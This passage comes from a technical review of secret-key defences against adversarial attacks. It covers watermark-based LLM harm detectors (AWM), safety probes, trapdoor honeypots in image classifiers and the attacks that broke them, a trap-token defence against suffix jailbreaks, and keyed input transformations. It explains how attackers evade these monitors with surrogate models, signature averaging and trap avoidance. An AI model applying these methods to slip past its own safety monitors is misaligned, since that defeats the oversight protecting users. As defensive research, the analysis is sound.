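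### Responses that might be weak under every key

If Aremu and colleagues are right that the remaining transfer comes from responses with a weak signal under every key, attackers should benefit from practising on several surrogates. Each extra surrogate removes prompts that evaded the earlier ones by luck. The remaining prompts should transfer more often, because a larger share of them would produce responses with a weak signal under every key.

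A simple model shows how quickly transfer should rise. Assume that 5% of harmful responses are weak under every key and always evade detection, and that each of the others evades any given key with a probability of 0.34, independently of other keys. The overall evasion rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34, or 0.37, as in the single-surrogate test. The probability that a response evades n keys is

P(n) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34^n

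A response that has evaded n surrogates evades the deployed detector with probability P(n+1)/P(n). The probability is 43% after one surrogate, 55% after two, 72% after three and 87% after four.

Aremu and colleagues tested an attack with four surrogate detectors. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 drew harmful responses and evaded all four surrogates, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded the deployed detector, about the same rate as with a single surrogate. With only 16 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, but all of it is well below 87%. If the true rate were 87%, the chance of six or fewer successes would be less than one in 100,000. The model predicts a rate inside the interval only if no more than about 1% of responses are weak under every key.

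A model with no shared weakness fits better. If every harmful response evades each key independently with a probability of 0.37, about 1.9% of them will evade four surrogates, or 19 in 1,000, and 37% of those will transfer. But the match with the observed 16 is weak evidence, because that number also depends on how many candidates produced a harmful response. If only 250 did, the model with a 5% shared weakness would also predict 16. The transfer rate is better evidence, but if the deployed LLM refused some of the 16 prompts and the researchers counted those refusals as failures, the evasion rate among harmful responses was higher than 37.5%.

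Real responses probably differ by degree instead of falling into two groups. If so, transfer would keep rising with each added surrogate, but more slowly, and 16 prompts are too few to rule that out.

If the shared weakness is small, most of the apparent transfer is the detector's ordinary miss rate. A detector that misses a large share of harmful responses under any one key will also miss many that an attacker has practised on, whether or not the practice helped. The secret key would then be effective, because the attacker gains little from the surrogates, but the detector would still miss too many harmful responses.

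However, even a 1% share of responses that are weak under every key could matter to an attacker with more surrogates. Under the model, any other response has almost no chance of evading 20 surrogates by luck, so a prompt that evaded all 20 would almost certainly evade the deployed detector too. Fine-tuning 20 surrogates would take about 80 hours on one graphics processor, which is very little under a threat model that allows the attacker unlimited computing power. A test with 20 surrogates would also show whether any responses are weak under every key.

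### Changes between the March version and the revision

The March 2026 version of the AWM paper called the jailbreak families mildly adaptive or adaptive because their prompts disguise a request or respond to the LLM's replies, but none of these attacks consulted a monitor. In the revision, Aremu and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for attacks that use a monitor's output, and they moved the results for all four families under non-adaptive attacks. The March version's AUROC values of 0.89 to 0.95 only measure detection of attackers who ignore the detector, though a reader could easily have taken them as evidence about attackers who know it.

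The March version also claimed that AWM is secure whatever computing power the attacker has. The revision calls the security argument empirical and accepts that better attacks may lower the detection rate. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because training keeps the LLM's word probabilities close to those of the base model but not identical, and the small differences depend partly on the key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could fine-tune one copy for every possible seed and look for the copy whose answers best match the deployed LLM's. With a 128-bit seed, no real attacker could do this, but only because real attackers have limited computing power.

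These measurements all come from the group that designed AWM, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. A later paper by Aremu and colleagues on tracing watermarked outputs to accounts cites AWM, but two of its three authors also worked on AWM. A replication would need little compute, since a full experimental run takes about 18 hours on a single graphics processor.

### What else has to stay secret

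By definition, the key is the method's only secret, but in practice a provider has to protect several other things. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can see the fine-tuned weights or hidden states, so we can only infer from the training loss what such attackers could learn.

Training pushes harmful and harmless responses apart along the key direction w, so their average hidden states should differ partly along w. An attacker who could run the fine-tuned model on labelled examples could compute both averages without knowing the seed. Some of the difference would reflect how the model already represented harm, but the attacker could measure that part in the public base model. The result would be only an estimate of w, which may be enough because an attacker can remove a spread-spectrum watermark with a roughly correct key.

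The provider therefore has to keep the fine-tuned weights private, so AWM cannot protect a model that people download and run themselves. An attacker who had those weights could also subtract the public weights from them, a risk that AWM shares with secret marks in the weights of released models. The provider has to keep the hidden states private too, because customers who received them through an interface, say for research, could estimate the direction without the weights. Each of the detector's verdicts can also leak some information about the key.

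The provider's staff are also a risk, because anyone who can read the weights or hidden states could estimate the secret direction without opening the key file. A log of who opened that file would not record this.

### Whether a closed model needs a key

Companies that build their own LLMs usually keep the weights and hidden states private. An attacker then has no hidden states on which to train a surrogate probe, so this secrecy already provides some of the protection a key would. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown weights of leading models may provide some randomness of their own. They write that AWM is most relevant where attackers can approximate the model, for example because the provider hosts an open one.

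Developers of closed models have published accounts of activation-based monitors that work without a key. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's models, describes how activation probes developed from a diagnostic tool into safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange between a user and the LLM, and suspicious exchanges go to a slower check that combines a probe with a separate classifier.

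In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so its false-positive rate was at most about a twentieth of the 1% in the AWM tests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, but none found a single strategy that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts working outside the bounty programme did find such strategies against an earlier version, which had two stages but no probes.

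Because Anthropic's classifiers block answers, a tester could often tell from a refusal that an attempt had failed, and adjust the next one. AWM's attackers get no such feedback. Anthropic's results are therefore some evidence that a probe without a key can withstand attackers who see its effects, as long as they can't see the weights. But the results don't show how much keeping the weights secret contributed, because no group of testers attacked the same system with access to the weights. They also aren't directly comparable with AWM's evasion rates, because Anthropic's system covers a much narrower range of harm and its testers had to find one strategy that worked for many questions.

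Cunningham and colleagues also found that attacks can make a model's answers less accurate, which AWM's evasion rates don't measure. They used difficult science questions to test two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without the disguises, but only 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Responses that evade AWM may also be less accurate or less complete than ordinary ones, but a judge that only labels responses harmful or safe can't measure by how much.

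*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) measures more directly how much keeping a model's weights secret protects it. The paper examines Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to choose which specialised scanner should check an attachment, so an attacker who misled it could get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner. When the attacker knew the weights, changing 10 bytes of a file misled the model about 90% of the time. The researchers then retrained the model from a different random starting point and kept the new weights secret. Attacks built on a single surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time, but the success rate rose as the attacker trained more surrogates and approached the rate for known weights.

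Magika and AWM give almost the same result with one surrogate, 35% and 37%, but they seem to diverge with several, since AWM's rate was no higher after four. A plausible reason is that every retrained copy of Magika learns the same task from similar data and tends to make similar mistakes. Many different sets of weights would then count as equivalent keys, in Bas and Furon's terms. AWM's directions, by contrast, are independent because the provider draws them at random. However, the two tests differ in strength. Nasr and colleagues optimised each file against all the surrogates at once, while the AWM test counted how many of 1,000 candidates evaded all four.

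Nasr and colleagues concluded that keeping retrained weights secret was not enough and developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this defence only 20% of the time.

AWM combines a random direction with private fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much each contributes. An experiment could separate them by fine-tuning an LLM exactly as AWM does and keeping the weights private, but publishing the direction. The attacker would train surrogates with the same direction but different random choices during training. If those attacks transferred no more often than attacks on AWM, most of the protection would be coming from the private weights, and very little from keeping the direction secret. None of the four monitors in the comparison was tested this way. The activation probe comes closest, but it uses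 an LLM whose weights are public, so its evasion rate of at least 0.79 can't be used to separate the effect of the secret direction from that of the private weights.

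## Trapdoors in image classifiers and the attacks that partly broke them

An older defence for image classifiers keeps much less secret than AWM does. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020, first posted in 2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues let the attacker read every model weight. They hide only a small pattern and the detector built from it.

Trapdoors are meant to defend against adversarial examples, images that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. For example, changing a few pixels might make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to bring the image closer to the wrong label. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the calculation.

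Defenders had tried for years to remove the weaknesses that make this possible, but stronger attacks kept defeating their defences. Shan and colleagues instead added a weakness that was easier to find than the natural ones, then watched for attackers who used it. They called it a trapdoor, though security engineers' general term for a deliberate weakness of this kind is a honeypot.

### Training the trapdoor and recording its signature

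A trapdoor Δ is a faint, fixed pattern assigned to one label. In the simplest version, it is a 6 × 6 square of random pixels in the bottom right corner, blended into the image at a tenth of full strength. To protect every label, the defender gives each one its own pattern of five smaller squares in random places.

The defender adds the pattern to some of the training images, changes their label to the trapdoor's label y_t, and trains the classifier F on altered and unaltered images together. The loss for an image x with true label y is

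ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary images, and the second rewards the label y_t when the pattern is present. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors in models. After training, the models gave at least 97% of images with a pattern that pattern's label, even in a face classifier with 1,283 trapdoors. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point.

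Next, the defender runs many trapdoored images through the model and averages their activations just before the output. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S. If the classifier gives a new image the label y_t, the detector compares that image's activations g(x) with the signature for y_t:

flag x if cos(g(x), S) > φ_t

The test has the same form as AWM's cosine test, with a threshold φ_t for each label, but the defender chooses a secret pattern of pixels instead of a secret direction. The direction is whatever the trained model produces for that pattern.

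Shan and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the model but no access to the detector or the training data. A "skilled" attacker also knows that the model may contain trapdoors, and an "oracle" attacker knows their exact shape, position and strength. If a trapdoor leaks, the defender can replace it and the detector, but as with AWM, this requires retraining the model.

### Why an attack should end at the trapdoor

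A gradient-based attack repeatedly adjusts an image to lower the model's loss on the label the attacker wants. Training with the trapdoor creates a large new minimum in that loss. If this minimum is wider and closer to the original image than the natural ones, most attacks should end there, and the resulting images should produce activations similar to the trapdoor's signature.

Shan and colleagues support this account with two theorems. Suppose the trapdoor works on at least a fraction 1 − μ of images. By the first theorem, an altered image gets the label y_t with probability at least 1 − μ if its activations have a cosine close to 1 with those of a trapdoored image. The second theorem allows the attacker's images to come from a different source than the defender's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two sources, the bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ = 0.03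 and ρ = 0.05, for example, such an attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

These results establish that images near the trapdoor fool the classifier. Detection relies on the converse, that images which fool the classifier lie near the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this and support it with experiments instead.

The proof also assumes that, once the trapdoor works, the strongest gradient from an ordinary image leads towards its trapdoored version. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) give a counterexample in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*. They combine an ordinary classifier with a second network that recognises trapdoors, and weight the second network only to the extent that a trapdoor is present. The combined model labels both clean and trapdoored images as the training requires. But on a clean image the second network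 has almost no influence, so the gradient leads to the classifier's natural weaknesses and the search never comes near the trapdoor. Ordinary training evidently didn't produce such a model in Shan and colleagues' experiments, though nothing in the loss rules it out.

### Detection of attackers who don't adapt

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces (YouTube Face). They used six standard attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small ones. CW and Elastic Net look for the smallest change that works. BPDA and SPSA are designed for models whose gradients are hard to use. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate, with a trapdoor for every label:

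| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | YouTube Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CW | 96.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Elastic Net | 98.6% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| BPDA | 100% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 96.3% |

At a 2% false-positive rate, the lowest figure was 88.3%. At either rate, the detector would flag many more harmless inputs than at the 1% rate used in the AWM tests.

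Stronger attacks made the trapdoor more effective. CW has a setting for how confidently the classifier should give the wrong label. When Shan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 50, a rival detector that measures the geometry of activations caught fewer than 2% of the images, while the trapdoor detector still caught at least 97%. Their explanation is that a more demanding search is less likely to stop in a small, natural local minimum and more likely to reach the large one created by the trapdoor.

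Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who practise on a copy of the model without trapdoors. Even when attackers had the original clean model, no more than 3% of their adversarial examples also worked on the trapdoored one. They concluded that trapdoor training changes a model so much that attacks no longer transfer. But all their attacks were targeted, meaning each had to produce one particular wrong label, and such attacks often transfer badly anyway. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, 3% to 14% of targeted attacks transferred from a substitute model, compared with 25% to 76% of attacks that could produce any wrong label. The substitutes were trained on a different image collection, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that trapdoor training explains only part of the low transfer rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against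 Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the trapdoor defence as working only against targeted attacks.

### Carlini's attacks on the signature

After a conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence against attacks designed for it. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes how he defeated the basic version. It took him two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break.

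Carlini began with an attacker who knows the signature. This attacker wants a wrong label and a low cosine similarity to the signature, and the usual method is to minimise a weighted sum of the two objectives. This method alone lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, whereas earlier attacks had left it at 0.97 or higher. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed.

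Optimising a weighted sum of the two objectives can waste steps, for example by lowering the cosine further when the image has already gone back to its correct label. Carlini's improved attack works on one objective at a time. It lowers the cosine while the label is wrong, and when the label is right it changes the label using only steps that leave the cosine roughly unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.02, meaning that adversarial images now resembled the trapdoor less than almost all ordinary images did. At a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of them.

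Carlini then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the signature. The defence depends on ordinary attacks ending near the trapdoor, so the attacker can run ordinary attacks on many images, average the resulting activations, and use that average as an estimate of the signature. Carlini gives no separate detection rate for this version but says it also breaks the defence.

A simple calculation shows why the estimate is likely to be good. Suppose that each adversarial example has a cosine of only 0.5 with the signature and otherwise differs from it at random. The average of n examples then has a cosine of

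0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/n)

with the signature. This comes to 0.88 for ten examples and 0.985 for a hundred. For comparison, a guess with a correlation of 0.4 was enough to remove the spread-spectrum watermarks that Cox and colleagues discussed.

Shan and colleagues included both attacks in the published paper. In their "oracle signature attack", the attacker knows the trapdoor exactly and can calculate its signature at any layer. On MNIST, with every label protected, this attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time. In their "vault attack", the attacker has only the weights and estimates the signature from adversarial examples. If the defender has planted several trapdoors for each label, the attacker sorts the examples into clusters and estimates one signature per cluster. They assumed in the test that the attacker knew how many trapdoors each label had. They write that either attack effectively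 breaks the basic defence.

### Comparing a random sample of neurons

As a remedy, they propose comparing the image with the signature on only a small random sample of neurons. In the traffic-sign model, about 900 neurons picked at random from the later layers were enough for detection. The defender can therefore change the sample with almost no effort and without retraining, which isn't possible with AWM's key.

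Shan and colleagues suspect that an attacker avoids the trapdoor greedily, making whichever changes lower the cosine fastest. If those changes fall on relatively few neurons, a small sample of neurons may miss most of the changes and still match the signature. When the defender sampled 5% of the neurons, the oracle signature attack's success rate fell from nearly 90% to 40%. The vault attack's success rate fell below 40% when the defender also planted several trapdoors per label.

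Each of these results rests on 50 attacks, ten on each of five models, so if the measured rate is 40%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. Attackers who can retry will also succeed more often. If the defender draws a new sample for every image and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, 78% of attackers will succeed within three attempts. Keeping one sample for longer would prevent this, but it has the usual drawback of a fixed key. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary.

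A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked the version with random sampling on CIFAR-10. Carlini was on the team, and the method developed his idea of working on one objective at a time. They first confirmed that the detector works against an attacker who ignores it. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector recognised the altered images with an AUROC of 0.994. Their attack succeeded every time at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with the 2% success rate reported in the earlier evaluation. Even at a threshold that would reject half of all harmless images, it succeeded 93% of the time. They sent the images to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the detector missed them.

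However, Bryniarski and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the detector, which would include the choice of neurons. Their result rules out random sampling as a defence when the attacker knows the sample. It doesn't show how well sampling works when the sample stays secret and keeps changing. The main evidence on this is still the small test on MNIST.

### What the attacker needed to know

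The vault attacker never learns the pattern, queries the detector or sees a threshold. In the basic version, the defence fails even though everything Shan and colleagues wanted to keep secret stays secret. The attacker only needs to know roughly which activations to avoid, and can work that out from the model's weights alone.

A longer or more random key would not have helped. Five squares with random positions and intensities already allow far too many patterns to guess, and the vault attacker doesn't try. The attacker estimates the signature by averaging examples from ordinary attacks, and needs fewer examples when those attacks end near the signature more reliably. If the trapdoor drew in attacks less reliably, the estimate would be worse, but the detector would also miss more ordinary attacks.

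Replacing a compromised trapdoor helps little, because the attacker can read the retrained model's weights too and repeat the estimate with the same program.

Carlini also describes an attacker who doesn't need an estimate. This attacker finds two adversarial versions of an image whose activations are perpendicular, and submits one at random. Carlini argues that a detector with a single signature can't catch more than half of such submissions, because no signature can be close to both versions. This holds only if the detector's cosine threshold is above about 0.71, since a signature midway between two perpendicular vectors has that cosine with each. Even so, an attacker can benefit just from having several very different ways to fool the classifier.

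The trapdoor attacks support the earlier inference that someone with AWM's weights or hidden states could estimate its direction by averaging. They also suggest that AWM's protection depends more on keeping the weights private than the emphasis on a secret key implies.

The two defences differ in what an attacker could do after finding the direction. A trapdoored classifier keeps all its natural weaknesses, so the attacker can use one that lies far from the trapdoor. AWM trains the signal into harmful responses themselves, so the attacker would have to find harmful responses that carry little of it. The evasion rates in the AWM tests suggest that attackers can find plenty of these even without knowing the direction.

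### Later honeypots

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the weakness that the vault attack exploits. A trapdoor adds the same pattern to every image, which they compare to early watermarks, whose secret pattern an attacker could recover by averaging. They instead spread many small traps, which they call attractors, across the space of possible images, so that each image has a different one nearby. They do this by adding a watermark decoder's output to the classifier's output. Each label corresponds to a secret watermark message, and an attack that pushes an image towards a label also writes that label's watermark into the image.

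The defence was tested at a 0.5% false-positive rate against attackers who knew the method but not the messages. One attack that uses only the classifier's final labels evaded detection 0.4% of the time on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10. Attacks that average the gradient over several steps or neighbouring images succeeded more often, up to 24% of the time.

But an attacker who can read the weights can detach the decoder and attack the bare classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a version that merges the two networks and uses a different, simpler watermark. Against that version, the averaging attacks succeeded up to 46% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that someone might also find a way to separate the merged networks. The attractors did little to stop attacks built on a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples from a substitute fooled the merged model 73% of the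 time, compared with 76% for a model with no defence. Adding a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples reduced the 73% to 13%.

Other researchers applied the idea to text. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) protects text classifiers against universal triggers, short strings of words that change the classifier's answer when added to almost any text. The defender picks several trapdoor words for each label, trains them into the model, and then trains a second classifier to recognise the activations they produce. *Setting the Trap* (2023) defends against an attacker who has slipped backdoors into the training data. Its method, which doesn't depend on a secret, attaches a small extra classifier to a language model's lowest layers, where backdoors are easier to learn than the real task, so that the extra classifier absorbs them.

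Honeypots have also become a defence against model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy on a model's answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes HoneypotNet, a 2025 method that adds a backdoor that activates only in the stolen copy, where the owner can detect it. The paper's own method tries to lead the thief towards decoy knowledge during the theft.

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026, later retitled *Snare*) describes the closest successor to trapdoors among defences for LLMs. It defends against jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The defender chooses 100 trap tokens and fine-tunes the LLM so that they score well in the search but lead to harmless answers. If a search succeeds anyway, its string will often contain trap tokens, which the defender can look for in the prompt.

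Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three open models, with 100 harmful requests for each pairing. Without a defence, 53% of attempts succeeded. With the traps, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (8%) got a harmful answer, and the defender could trace 109 of those (88%). The abstract gives a success rate below 0.01%, counting only untraceable jailbreaks, but in the paper's results that rate is about 1%. The tracing rate depends heavily on one attack, which accounted for 91 of the jailbreaks, all traceable. For the other four attacks together, the defender could trace 18 of 33.

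Tracing may also flag up to one in five harmless prompts, because Du and colleagues propose a threshold that 80% of ordinary prompts do not exceed.

One test used attackers who knew between 20% and all of the trap tokens and avoided them. None of their attempts succeeded, but the test covered only one attack on one model with 25 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. That attack had succeeded only 28% of the time on the undefended model, while another had reached 94%. When the attackers knew only some of the tokens, some of their strings still contained others, but knowing them all left nothing to trace. The tracing half of the defence therefore depends entirely on keeping the tokens secret.

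## Image classifiers that apply a secret transformation

A trapdoor adds a secret weakness to a classifier but doesn't change the images it receives. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) instead proposed scrambling every image with a secret key before the classifier processes it. The defender trains the classifier on scrambled images and later scrambles every submitted image in the same way. Without the key, an attacker can't compute what the classifier receives, and so can't compute the gradient.

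Taran and colleagues started from Kerckhoffs's principle and made everything public except the key. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and training data and can see the label the classifier gives any image, but can't look inside the running system. They warned that anyone who saw the scrambled images could easily find the key or train a substitute for the scrambling step. They also wanted each device, such as a self-driving car, to have its own key, which means training a separate classifier for each device.

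### A small example with secret signs

Suppose a program describes an image with four transform coefficients, numbers that measure how strongly certain coarse and fine patterns appear in it. The key is a list of four signs, say +, −, −, +. The defender multiplies each coefficient by its sign, and the classifier adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The score is therefore

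x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄

An attacker who knows the signs can lower x₁ and x₄ by 0.1 and raise x₂ and x₃ by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4. An attacker who has the classifier but not the key might assume that the score is a plain sum and lower all four coefficients by 0.1. Two of these changes lower the score and two raise it, so the score stays the same. With 100 coefficients and random signs, the first attacker would lower the score by 10. The second would typically change it by about 1, raising it half the time.

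But an attacker can ignore the defended classifier and train an ordinary one on unscrambled images. That classifier would learn that x₁ and x₄ count towards "cat" and x₂ and x₃ count against it, because that is how cats differ from other things in the training images. The defended classifier combined with its secret signs applies the same rule, so any attack that fools the ordinary classifier also fools the defended one.

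The same is true of any linear classifier, because it can fully compensate for flipped signs or rearranged pixels. A secret transformation can stop this attacker only if training on scrambled images changes what the network learns. It does for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling breaks up. Losing those patterns also tends to make the networks less accurate.

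### Several keyed classifiers that vote

In their 2018 tests, Taran and colleagues rearranged the pixels of each image with one secret permutation. Three versions of the CW attack fooled an ordinary classifier almost every time. With the permutation, the error rate under these attacks was 9% to 15% on handwritten digits and 12% to 13% on small pictures of clothing. Without any attack, the permutation raised the error rate from 1% to 3% on digits and from 7.5% to 11.5% on clothing.

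The loss of accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are more complex. Permuting all the pixels raised the error on unaltered photographs from 21% to 47%. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, tried to recover the lost accuracy by training several classifiers with different keys and adding up their scores for each label. With 25 classifiers, the error was still 39%.

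They had more success with secret sign flips, as in the example above. Each classifier received images with signs flipped in only one of three frequency bands, so most of the picture stayed recognisable. Together, fifteen such classifiers misclassified 19% of unaltered photographs and 21% to 23% under the three attacks.

Another of their tests suggests that the key contributed little to this result. They set all the coefficients in the same three bands to zero instead of flipping signs. The bands were fixed, so this version had no secret. With three classifiers, the error under attack was 23% to 27%, compared with 22% to 26% with secret signs. Taran and colleagues seem to have computed the attacks on an ordinary classifier. Because CW makes the smallest change that causes a misclassification, its images lie just across that classifier's boundary, and almost any altered classifier may label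 them correctly.

### A secret code for each label

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) puts the secret in the classifier's output. The defender gives each label a random string of zeros and ones and trains the network to output the right string for each image. If the output matches no label's string, the system flags the image as adversarial. The attacker knows the ordinary network and the defence, but not the strings or the weights of the new final layer.

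On handwritten digits, the key-based network labelled 98.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary network. Its false-positive rate was therefore at most 1.4%. Zhao and colleagues report detection rates of 94% to 99% for three kinds of attack. They count an adversarial image as detected if the system flags it or labels it correctly, so these figures are the share of attacks that failed. Longer strings improved detection but lowered accuracy from 98.7% with 5 bits to 97.7% with 60.

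Zhao and colleagues compare the strings to a cipher key with too many possible values to try. But each position in the strings divides the ten digits into two groups, and there are only 511 ways to do that. An attacker could train a network on all 511 divisions and search for an image that it puts in the same group as "7" every time. Such an image would probably produce the string for "7" whatever strings the defender had drawn. The reported rates are for attacks computed on the ordinary network, so they are little guide to how well the defence would resist this kind of attacker.

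### Scrambling within small blocks

In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) kept more of the accuracy by scrambling only within small blocks. A block of 4 × 4 pixels contains 48 colour values, and the defender changes every block in the same way. AprilPyone and Kiya tested three versions. Shuffling rearranges the 48 values, inversion flips half of them between dark and light, and encryption replaces half with the output of a cipher.

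In these tests, the attacker has everything except the key, including the defended classifier's weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the PGD attack, first with a guessed key and then with a key the attacker improved by searching.

| Version | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacks that succeeded, guessed key | Attacks that succeeded, after key search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 100% | – |
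| Shuffling | 91.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Inversion | 93.4% | 4.6% | 77.8% |
| Encryption | 92.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and PGD with a guessed key succeeded 4% to 7% of the time.

The key search starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier then labels more images correctly. It defeated inversion because a partly correct key improves accuracy, so the attacker can tell whether each swap helps. Inversion has about 32 trillion possible keys, but the search tried only about 11,000 swaps. Encryption has just as many choices of which values to change, yet it resisted the search. The number of keys therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find a useful one, as Bas and Furon had found for watermarks.

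### Learning a substitute for the secret step

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who has the classifier's weights doesn't need to search for the key. The attacker replaces the secret transformation with a small trainable layer and, keeping the classifier's own weights fixed, trains the layer until the defended classifier labels the training images correctly. Once the layer approximates the transformation, the attacker can compute gradients through it and use any standard attack.

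In the example with four coefficients, the attacker would adjust a multiplier for each coefficient until the classifier recognised cats. Those multipliers would be the secret signs, or numbers close to them. The defender fitted the weights to the key, so the attacker can use the weights to work out what the key has to do.

Rusu and colleagues tried this attack on their own implementation of block-wise shuffling. The classifier labelled 97% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none of the attacked ones under either of the two limits they set on how far the attacker could change an image. Under one of those limits, attacks built on other models had left the accuracy at 69%, so testing with only those attacks would have made the defence look fairly strong. Rusu and colleagues concluded that a defence can follow cryptographic principles and still be open to efficient attacks.

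Rusu and colleagues did not attack inversion or encryption. Their method would probably also work against inversion, since a linear layer with an added constant can imitate it. Encryption might need a more flexible substitute. Taran and colleagues had foreseen that attackers might train a substitute, but ruled this out by assuming that nobody could see inside the system. Rusu and colleagues' attack needs the weights, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 and 2019 results.

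Rusu and colleagues also designed a transformation that is harder to imitate. For each image, the defender fits a small neural network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. The fitting always starts from the same random values, which a secret 64-bit seed determines. The classifier receives activations from the middle of this network instead of the colours. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

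| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Ten surrogates with keys of the attacker's own | 76% |
| One model trained to resist attacks, without any key | 39% |
| All 23 surrogates and other models together | 37% |
| Learned substitute for the secret step | 35% |

Rusu and colleagues tried to guess the key, but the best of 100,000 random keys gave an accuracy of only 57% on a small set of unaltered images. Attackers who never learned the key still reduced the accuracy from 93% to 35%. Rusu and colleagues claim only that the transformation hinders attacks, not that the classifier is robust. The transformation also roughly doubles the computation for each image.

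Copies of the defence with other keys helped the attacker much less than a single model without the defence. Ignoring the detector also seemed to work better in the AWM tests, but the samples there may have differed. The comparison is more reliable in this test because all the attacks started from the same images. Testing only with surrogates that use other keys can therefore greatly overestimate the protection, even when the surrogates copy the method exactly.

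### Fresh randomness for every image

Some defenders avoid a long-term key by changing each image at random before classifying it. They may add noise, resize the image by a random amount, or apply a random series of transformations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how to get round many of these defences. The attacker runs the randomised classifier many times on the same image and averages the gradients. The parts of the gradient that depend on the random choice tend to cancel, while the part common to all the choices remains. If the random part is five times as large as the common part in a single run, averaging 100 runs reduces it to half the size of the common part. The attacker can then change the image in a way that fools the classifier for most random choices, including ones the defender has not made yet.

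Defenders can't easily remove this common part, because the classifier needs it too. Suppose the defender in the small example drew new signs for each image without passing them on to the classifier. A high x₁ would then count towards "cat" as often as against it, so the classifier would have to ignore that coefficient and rely on features that the random signs don't affect, which an attacker can change. If the classifier did receive the signs, it could undo the flips and would behave like an ordinary classifier. Taran and colleagues made a similar argument for fixed keys in 2019, writing that without a secret shared between training and use, a classifier learns to perform well only on average over the random choices.

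A fixed key doesn't have this limitation, because the classifier only has to work with one transformation and can behave quite differently from classifiers with other keys. When AprilPyone and Kiya averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys, at most 5.2% of the attacks succeeded. But a fixed key gives an attacker who has the weights a single target, so a learned substitute can work.

Averaging remains a standard test for randomised defences. *DRIFT* (2025) compares several defences that alter the image before classification, under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. The accuracy of BaRT, which applies a random combination of image transformations, fell close to zero on all four classifiers tested. JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, did as badly. The paper reports that its own defence stayed accurate under the same attacks, but that evidence comes from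 the defence's designers.

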